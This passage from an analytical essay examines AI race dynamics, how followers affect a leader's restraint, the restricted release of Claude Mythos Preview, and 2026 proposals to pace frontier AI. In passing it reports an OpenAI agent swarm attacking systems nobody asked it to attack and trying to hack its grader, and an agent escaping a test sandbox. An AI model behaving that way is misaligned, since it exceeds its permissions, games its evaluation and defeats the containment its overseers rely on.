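Starting with many labs doesn't guarantee that power will stay dispersed, though. If the first to succeed gains a decisive advantage, even a race among ten labs ends with one winner. Katzke and Futerman argue on these grounds that a US race to build superintelligence would itself threaten liberal democracy, even if the US won.

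The objection is therefore stronger against mergers than against a shared limit on speed. In Gan's model, three separate labs under a common rule are as safe as a single lab. Someone would have to enforce the rule, which concentrates power in another way, but being able to slow down AI development doesn't give a regulator ownership of the most capable system.

### What the disagreements leave standing

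The safest conclusion is that racing against one close rival is more dangerous than developing AI with none. Gan and Polborn agree on this but disagree about nearly everything that follows. The effect of a third or fourth rival on each lab's caution is uncertain, because it depends on the size of the prize and how much of the danger a lab thinks is its own. Total risk probably still rises, as long as each lab can cause a catastrophe independently. The models give little support for treating the tenth lab as much worse for incentives than the fifth.

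All of these conclusions are about close rivals. In Gan's model, every lab starts with the same compute and technology, and in Polborn's, any player can become as powerful as any other by loosening its restrictions. Real developers are months apart, so treating all ten within a year of the frontier as equals would overstate the pressure on the leaders, unless the labs behind could catch up when the leaders slowed down.

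## 2026: whether followers undo a leader's restraint

In September 2026, ten developers were within a year of the frontier, and six of them were six or seven months behind it. If the leaders slowed down, those six would be the first to threaten the slowdown. How much of it they could undo would depend on when they caught up and what they did next.

### The arithmetic of catching up

If the leaders stop and the nearest follower, seven months behind, keeps its pace, the frontier stands still for seven months. The follower then catches up, which ends the leaders' lead, and starts to push the frontier forward. Every later level of capability arrives seven months later than it would have.

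A follower that learns from the leaders' new models would slow down when they do. Let L be the lag, u the leaders' new speed as a fraction of their old one, and d the part of the follower's speed that depends on the leaders' progress. The follower then moves at 1 − d(1 − u) and draws level after

L / ((1 − u)(1 − d)) months.

By then the frontier is L/(1 − d) months later than it would have been. For a lag of seven months:

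| | Independent follower (d = 0) | Half-dependent follower (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders stop | Level after 7 months, frontier 7 months late | Level after 14 months, frontier 14 months late |
| Leaders go at half speed | Level after 14 months, frontier 7 months late | Level after 28 months, frontier 14 months late |

If the leaders go at half speed instead of stopping, an independent follower takes twice as long to draw level, but the total delay is still seven months. The leaders can only choose how quickly to use it up.

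The right-hand column may be too optimistic, because followers would probably slow down only once they reached the current frontier. In that case, the frontier would stand still for seven months and then advance slowly. If the follower then continued at half its old speed, a year after the leaders stopped the frontier would have advanced by the equivalent of two and a half months of normal progress.

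The leaders can pause without using up their whole lead. If they stop for five months and then return to full speed, they are still two months ahead, and they can do this without any follower's agreement. But their lead is then shorter, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a shorter lead makes the leader less careful.

In Gan's model, a lab that wants to slow to half speed also has to cut the share of its compute that goes to capability research by much more than half. Cutting the share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to only 22, because the lab's total compute keeps growing whatever it decides and extra compute has diminishing returns. By the same formula, doubling the period to 36 months would require cutting the share to about 3.4 percent.

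### When the leader waits for the follower

So far the follower keeps going when it reaches the front. It might stop there instead, for the same reasons as the leaders did. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when it would. Their model has these rules:

1. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and each can see how capable the other is.
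2. A safety threshold, which stands for the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g. This is slower than the firms' top speed.
3. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and the danger depends on how far above it is. The less capable firm adds nothing to the danger.
4. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
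5. Until then, a firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's does.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, the firm that is behind races. The leader climbs to a chosen distance above the threshold, which may be zero, then waits for the threshold or its rival to catch up. If the firms are level and not too far above the threshold, both wait for it and then rise with it.

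The follower races in the safer of the two patterns, but this does no harm because only the leader's capability creates danger. Suppose the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed and the leader's capability rises with it. A follower seven months behind can then race for 14 months before it reaches the threshold, as in the half-speed row of the table above. The danger returns only if the follower keeps racing past that point.

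Whether it carries on depends on the hazard that racing would create. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the actual, changing rate does.

| Effective hazard | Which patterns are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Low: below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Intermediate | Both racing and pacing |
| High: above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

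The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profit that two firms get from racing together instead of rising with the threshold. If the hazard is below this cutoff, each firm prefers the race despite its dangers. The upper cutoff is the extra growth a firm gets from racing when its rival's path is fixed. If the hazard is above this cutoff, a leader will slow down for a while even when it expects its rival never to do so.

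For example, suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by 35 percent and cuts its rival's by 18 percent (α is 0.3 and β is 0.2). If the threshold rises at half of top speed, the cutoffs are hazards of 5 and 15 percent a year. If it rises at 90 percent of top speed, they fall to 1 and 3 percent. Faster safety research therefore makes firms more willing to pace themselves, because they give up less by waiting for it.

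In the intermediate region, a follower can undo the leader's restraint, and whether it does depends on what the firms expect of each other. If the follower will race whatever happens, a leader that slows down gets a short period of safety but loses its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, this leaves the leader 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start, so it doesn't slow down. If the follower will stop at the threshold, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety, which both firms prefer.

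Pacing also has to start in time. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the leader in the pacing pattern keeps racing forever, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and still leave it exposed to danger. In this model, stopping doesn't make an existing system safe until the threshold catches up with it.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some time after developing it. A firm that has promised to pace itself can then race unseen during that delay and build a lead. Pacing fails at low hazard whatever the delay, survives any delay at high hazard, and in between survives only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 15 percent a year, the longest tolerable delay is about six months at a hazard of 5.5 percent a year, one year at 6 percent and almost six years at 10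 percent. Secrecy therefore matters most when pacing is barely worthwhile. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, so delays of about that length are realistic. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten these delays.

The two-firm model shows that a follower can race to catch up without undoing the leader's restraint, but not how likely this is with ten firms. Every firm that reached the frontier would have to prefer stopping there, so the outcome would depend on whichever firm gained most from extra capability or believed least in the danger. The model leaves out this weakest-link problem because both its firms have the same incentives and beliefs. A leader among ten may also have several close rivals. If it stops and they don't, the frontier stays where it is only until the second-placed firm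 closes a small gap.

### When one lab slows down alone

Gan's model is closer to a race among several near-equals. When its three labs race, they put 50 percent of their compute into capability research and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. A lab that slows down removes only its own third of the danger. Gan then fixes one lab's share of compute at a lower level and lets the other two respond.

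| Share of compute one lab spends on capability research | Share its rivals then choose | Risk if only that lab holds back | Risk if a rule binds all three | Part of the rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, the most extreme case, one lab almost stops. Its rivals slow down a little too, so they don't undo its restraint. If they had carried on at 50 percent, the risk would have been about 61 percent instead of 57. But the lab gives up nearly all its research and achieves just over a quarter of what a common rule would.

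When one lab holds back, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Each rival now has a better chance of winning the prize. With more than two labs, each month of head start also adds more to that chance than before, which is a reason to speed up. But because the rival already expects to receive more, the gain is smaller in proportion to what it would lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. After a small act of restraint among N evenly matched labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is worth less. Two labs always slow down together. For rivals to slow down in a larger group, the prize must be worth more than three times that business with three labs, eight times with four, and 15 times with five. One lab's restraint is therefore more likely to make the others speed up when there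 are more labs.

Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole takeoff period, so no lab can hold back for a few months and wait to see whether its rivals follow. The table therefore probably understates how well leading by example works. But it may also overstate it, because Gan holds the restrained lab to its promise, and a lab that was free to change its mind would speed up again.

### How people behave when they fall behind

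These models assume that firms calculate well. In an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, pairs of people played a race for small sums of money. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round. Each player got 2 points if both chose Unsafe and 1 if both chose Safe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

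The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. Winners, but not losers, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The probability of the setback rose in proportion to the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Fernández Domingos and Han had also registered a prediction in advance that people who liked gambling in a separate task would play Unsafe more often. It failed, as did their prediction about the two higher risk levels. They then added the 10 percent version and looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions.

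The clearest pattern was imitation. In the most detailed regression, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 80 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe next if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.61, p = 0.002). But in a second regression, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the coefficient fell to 0.28 (p = 0.057). The drop may mean that some pairs contained two reckless players. But a pair may also have become reckless because its members copied each other, in which case the second regression understates the real effect.

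The weaker effect of falling behind depended on what both players had done in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients of the most detailed regression gives the change in the log-odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step a player was ahead:

| Previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.30 |
| Only the opponent Unsafe | −0.08 |
| Only the player Unsafe | +0.17 |
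| Both Unsafe | +0.21 |

After two Safe choices, a player one step further behind had about 34 percent higher odds of switching to Unsafe. After two Unsafe choices, the player in front was more likely to choose Unsafe again. This may be because Unsafe moves are faster, so habitually reckless players tend to be in the lead. That could hide a real effect of falling behind, but the data can't separate the two. The regression explains only a small part of players' choices.

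The rules also favour risk-taking by the player who is behind. A player who chooses Unsafe and still loses keeps all their earnings, and one player's setback never hurts the other. A real follower that caused a catastrophe while catching up would probably suffer from it too.

Pham and colleagues ran the version with more than two companies, using two small OpenAI language models as players. The models played 180 races in groups of three, four and five.

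| Model | Unsafe choices with 3 companies | With 4 | With 5 | When leading | When last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% | 20% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% | 84% | 87% |

GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was behind, but the prompt affected its choices far more than its position did. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time in the lead and 50 percent in last place. The researchers checked comprehension on a different small model, which answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Changing the number of companies also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, so the differences between group sizes are weak evidence of how the number of companies affects behavior.

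### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In one recent case, a leader held back a model and its rivals' progress is on record. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it didn't plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

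Anthropic restricted only the model's release and went on improving it, so frontier capability kept advancing. The restriction was meant to give defenders time before others had an equally capable tool.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several models on the same 32-step simulated attack as Kimi K3. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

| Model | Developer | Month of results (2026) | Complete attacks |
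|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | May | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Anthropic | May | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July | 1 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports. OpenAI equalled that first result within about a month, by the figures in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, although the newer version of Mythos Preview did better and also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before. On a separate set of expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 69 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. (AISI's April figure for Mythos Preview on its expert tasks was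 73 percent, so a difference of two or three points means little.)

OpenAI almost certainly didn't build GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's announcement, because a month is too short. OpenAI was a near-equal already heading for the same level, much as Anthropic and Google were when ChatGPT came out. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who took the comparison as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. The comparison could equally mean that both companies had reached a dangerous level and only Anthropic had restricted its model so tightly.

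Chinese and open-weight models took longer. In July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model in April. So more than three months after Anthropic's announcement, K3 was closer to the generation before Mythos Preview than to Mythos Preview.

AISI had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match its April results between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that the estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

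The date for open-weight models may matter more than the date for OpenAI. OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 on servers it controls, so it can block requests and close accounts. Nobody can do that with a downloaded model, and users can remove its safeguards, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible", according to the article.

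The defenders made some use of the time. By early June, Anthropic's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Many partners were also using the model to write fixes and to check new software before releasing it.

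Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, and Anthropic says the slow part is now verifying flaws, reporting them and getting the repaired software into use. It doesn't say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had repaired, so it is hard to say how much safer the software had become by the time rivals caught up. The count also comes from Anthropic, which sells the model. Publishing a flaw before it is repaired could help attackers, which is one reason to keep such findings private for a while.

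Anthropic has since loosened the restriction in steps. In June it gave a successor, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted partners. The US government then suspended access under export controls and later let Anthropic restore access for some American organisations, according to notices on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In October, Anthropic opened a programme through which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

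If OpenAI's matching model counts as the end of this delay, it was short compared with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2, whose first public copy took six months to appear. But the organisations that received Mythos Preview could use the time to fix weaknesses an attacker could exploit, so even a delay of a few months may have prevented some harm. AISI's simulations can't show how much harm the delay prevented, because they had no active defenders and the models started with access to the network.

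### Which dangers followers can bring back

Followers matter immediately for any danger their existing models pose. If a year-old model can help someone commit a serious crime, the leaders can't prevent that by holding back their next one. Followers also matter immediately for accidents that could happen at any laboratory, because a leader that stops removes only its own share of the risk, as in Gan's model. Close rivals can also affect the leaders before catching up with them. OpenAI reportedly rushed to release ChatGPT because it feared chatbots that its rivals hadn't yet released.

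Advanced hacking is different because only the leaders could do it at first, so their restraint delays the danger by roughly the time followers take to catch up. Whether that delay is long enough depends on the defence. A software company can repair a serious flaw in days or weeks, so a lag of four to seven months may be enough for the most important repairs. The same lag would probably be too short to develop a vaccine or improve ventilation in public buildings against a new biological weapon. In that case, the leaders would need the followers to hold back too, or some way to keep the most dangerous abilities out of models that anyone can download.

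As long as followers stay behind, they don't matter for a danger that only the world's most capable system poses. But if the leaders stop, a follower that keeps going becomes the most capable developer once it has closed the gap, and its choices then matter as much as theirs did.

A leader's restraint can delay dangerous AI for longer than its lead if safety improves in the meantime. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower is harmless until it passes the safety threshold, and a leader that stops at the threshold gives safety research time to raise it. A follower seven months behind reaches the threshold in seven months if safety research makes no progress, in 14 months if the threshold rises at half the follower's speed, and in almost six years if it rises at 90 percent of that speed.

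## June to December 2026: who would have to agree to slow down

In the second half of 2026, the heads of the two leading companies both called for slower AI development. In 2023 the call for a pause had come mostly from outside those companies. The new proposals differ on who has to take part, ranging from one company acting alone to the governments of the United States and China.

### Anthropic's offer and a statement by staff

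On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. The Council on Foreign Relations called it a significant report on the pace of the race. The Anthropic Institute, the part of the company that studies AI's effects on society, wrote that it would expect Anthropic to slow or pause if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same. Ojha, in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, stressed that Anthropic wanted a slowdown coordinated across countries as well as companies.

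How demanding this condition is depends on what "near" means. By the count for September 2026, only OpenAI was within three months of Anthropic. Moonshot AI, Google and Alibaba were also within six months, and within twelve months the count rose to nine rivals, four of them Chinese. So Anthropic's offer needed between one and nine rivals to agree, and on the wider readings a single Chinese company could cancel it by carrying on. Anthropic didn't claim to know how anyone would verify a slowdown. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company planned to spend the following months discussing with governments, researchers and rival companies whether a slowdown could work.

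On 28 July, employees of the American AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories that month, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The policy researchers Fist and Khan later counted more than 1,300, from every American company at the frontier. The signatories asked the government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Pacing means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up.

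This request was much easier to satisfy, because the statement called for the means to slow down and left the decision for later. One government could start the work alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which was easy for them because it didn't commit either company to a slower pace.

### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded its work. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet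 by hijacking computers.

The plan has three steps, each with a wider circle of participants:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
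3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

The first step doesn't slow anybody down, but it would let rivals believe a later promise to slow down. The second needs the American government as well as the companies, even if only the companies would sign the deal. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

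Most of the companies needed for the second step responded well. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that evening. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier, and neither Washington nor Beijing took up the idea. Sam Altman also agreed to something looser than Amodei's plan. He backed shared standards and independent auditors but warned against concentrating power over AI in a few hands, Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for international standards with the United States in the lead.

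On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law for the second step. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The law would instead require risk assessments, government testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit speed in two ways.

One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model, during which it couldn't use that model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The other is a set of capability thresholds. A government agency could stop a company from training or releasing a model that passes a threshold without good enough safeguards. In September Amodei had also considered a cap on the compute that companies use for capability research. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules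 in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) explains that Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. A cap would be closer to the common rule in Gan's model.

A law has a big advantage over an agreement among companies because it also binds companies that don't exist yet. xAI, for example, barely existed when the pause letter was published in 2023. But an American law wouldn't bind Moonshot AI or DeepSeek, and evaluators embedded in California companies can't monitor what people do with model weights downloaded from a company in Beijing.

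### OpenAI's shared limits and Kaplan's reply

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies could raise a limit as safety methods improved, but only after showing that they had adequate safeguards for the next level. They wanted a commitment from "every frontier lab". Altman and Brockman also wrote that competition gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power, so they apparently don't regard the number of rivals as a problem in itself.

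Constantin pointed out that Altman and Brockman didn't propose a first limit, or explain who would check compliance or what would happen if a company broke the rules. In September, OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models on its own, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment. Altman and Brockman said that the pause had "a real competitive cost", and offered this as a reason for shared rules.

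Unlike a limit on speed, a limit on capability lets companies agree at different times, because the leaders reach it first. A company nine months behind can continue at full speed for nine months and has to accept the limit only when it gets there, like the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern. An agreement could therefore start with two companies, but it would fail later if a follower reached the limit and refused to stop.

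Such a limit needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Then

perplexity = e^loss.

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure in November and published the company's scores going back to GPT-3.5.

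Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. He described Pachocki's idea as one each lab could adopt by itself. All labs would use the same limits, and each would promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Parallel promises might comply with competition law more easily than a contract would, but they let each company decide for itself whether it has met the condition.

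Kaplan thought loss was an excellent research tool but had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text, so it misses the reinforcement learning that follows. Companies could also game it, and a limit on loss would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, so the two models have the same pretraining, and a limit on pretraining loss would have treated them as equals. Such a limit would also understate the ability of a follower that relied heavily on distillation late in training. A Chinese company could therefore match the leaders' capability without reaching the limit that had stopped them.

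### Whether the American lead is long enough

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argued in his September essay that if China does not slow down too, democracies can slow only by as much as American companies are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, those projects could take the lead. He warned that the Chinese projects might take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and that if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily.

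Judging by released models, the lead was about six months in September 2026. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland estimated how long various measures would delay dangerous capabilities. He works at the AI Futures Project, whose assumptions Gan used. All his estimates are medians of very wide ranges and assume that companies apply the waiting periods to every new model.

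| Slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| What Amodei hoped for in September | "even an extra year or two" |
| What Lifland thinks necessary | Many years |

Postponing a training run has so little effect because the rest of the company's research continues. The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, so the delays add up.

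American companies could therefore adopt Amodei's waiting period without anyone in China agreeing, though waiting might use up most of their lead. They couldn't wait a year or two without China's agreement, let alone many years. Lifland concluded that an international agreement is probably necessary, because he doesn't think researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even with AI's help.

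Amodei seems more hopeful on both points. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his view that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to restrain it. He backs three bills to tighten controls on technology exports. Anthropic hoped to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months through chip controls and an end to distillation, which matches the year or two that Amodei wanted.

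If the American leaders stopped, the controls would have to slow Chinese developers to half their normal speed for a six-month lead to last a year. For the lead to last two years, they would have to slow them to a quarter of normal speed, and for five years, to a tenth.

They might also slow down on their own if they depend heavily on American models. *America First* argues that pacing in the United States would probably slow open models elsewhere too, so coordination among American companies might be enough. It starts from a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech, made after Moonshot AI released a new model, and calls the whole argument speculation. It also imagines companies publishing new capabilities more slowly while developing them at nearly the same pace in private. That might preserve the American lead, since followers would have less to copy, but it wouldn't help with the danger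 Amodei described, of AI improving itself inside the leading companies.

Using a lead as a safety margin also carries a political risk. Bauschard thinks the claim that a Chinese lead would mean Chinese military dominance is more asserted than demonstrated, since model capabilities are only one part of national power. He warns that a large American lead could make Beijing think it has limited time to act, and cites a report with a scenario in which China moves against Taiwan or disrupts American AI development before the lead becomes permanent. So export controls that lengthen the lead may make the third step of Amodei's plan harder. There has been a little progress on that step. In November Amodei applauded the White House for moving towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

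Lifland would reverse the order. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. This last resort is the same as Amodei's rule, except that the United States would have less of its lead left. For example, a three-month pause would use up half of a six-month lead before anyone knew whether China would respond.

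Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how long it takes to make superintelligent AI safe, which nobody can currently measure. The evidence favours Lifland on the narrower question of the lead. Six months is enough for the measures Anthropic has proposed, but not for the extra time that Amodei himself said could greatly reduce the risk.

The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies is too narrow for risks of this size, and that the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks should help set the standards through a United Nations process. Most of those countries couldn't build a frontier model, so a slowdown could work without them, and the case for including them rests on what they could lose if it failed.

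### The case against slowing

One objection is that the danger is exaggerated. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't see the cause for concern, and that Anthropic's evidence, that AI was writing more and more code, showed the technology was useful, not that it was about to run away. He said this in June, before the attack by OpenAI's agents and before Amodei reported that progress had accelerated. The objection has weakened since, although faster research doesn't prove that people will lose control of AI.

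Slowing down also postpones benefits. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, even a delay of a few months would mean many deaths that earlier cures would have prevented. Slowing down would be worth it only if it reduced the risk of a much larger disaster by enough to outweigh those deaths.

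Leavy (2026) raises the objection about rivals in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The objection is strongest against a long slowdown by American companies alone. It is much weaker against a 14-day or even a 90-day waiting period, which by Lifland's figures would leave those companies ahead, and it has no force against a limit that China also accepted.

Critics also accuse the leaders of wanting to protect their position. *What's Happening Now* quotes the economist Luis Garicano, who said that open weights are the main threat to the profits of frontier models, and that frightening everyone would naturally lead to a ban on open weights. It also quotes Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, who called Anthropic's June report "perfectly timed for the IPO", the company's first sale of shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed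 out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and concluded that the industry shouldn't be the one to regulate it.

The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. A waiting period hurts the leaders most, because their models are the best at AI research. A fixed limit on capability also holds the leaders back first and lets others catch up. Testing and embedded evaluators burden small companies more than large ones, and export controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. None of Amodei's five principles is a ban on open weights, but an agency that could block risky releases might well start with open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

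In *An open letter to Dario* (2026), software engineer Jake Gold proposed a rule that would hurt the leaders far more. Any company that offered a model to the public would have to publish its weights the same day. Gold argued that this would slow the race. Gan's model gives the idea some support, because labs that publish everything immediately have no lead to race for. But the rule exempts models that companies use only internally, so they could still race in private. It would also give followers every released capability, including any that criminals could misuse.

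### Who has joined so far

By December 2026, three kinds of arrangement had defined who was included. The first was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

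France led the second, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

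The third is state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold and takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

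The table compares these circles with the ten developers that were within twelve months of the frontier in September.

| Circle | Frontier developers missing | Limits speed? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Thinking Machines, Z.ai | No |
| Paris Call | At least Google and Meta | No |
| California and New York laws | DeepSeek, judging by its training compute, and probably Thinking Machines, judging by its revenue | No |

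The thresholds in the laws spare small companies paperwork, but they are poor at identifying followers. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was trained with about a tenth of the compute in California's threshold, although the model was within a year of the frontier. A revenue threshold also misses a company without products, like Safe Superintelligence. A state would struggle to enforce a fine against a Chinese company that only publishes weights.

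The Accord has the best membership for a short slowdown. It includes every American developer within a year of the frontier except Thinking Machines, so its members could hold the frontier back for about six months, though they didn't promise to.

Gan argues that the Accord won't slow the race. It commits the companies to four layers of safety controls and audits, but it sets no penalties and lets each company choose how much compute to spend on capability research, so each still gains as much as before from speeding up. Audits might lead companies to do more safety work, but that wouldn't reduce the risk enough. If all three labs in Gan's main example had to spend 25 percent of their compute on safety, five times the usual share, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. If they also had to follow a common rule on speed, it would fall to about 4 percent.

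This is convincing as far as incentives go, but Gan's model leaves out what auditors might make possible later. Companies that already have independent auditors inside could verify each other's promises about speed much sooner than companies starting from nothing. If those auditors can see how much compute goes to research, the Accord would be more useful as preparation for a slowdown than as a substitute for one.

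### Promises that depend on rivals

A follower can also affect a leader without overtaking it, through clauses in the leader's safety policy. Such policies describe the safeguards a company will have in place before it trains or releases a dangerous model. Several allow weaker safeguards if other companies don't adopt similar ones.

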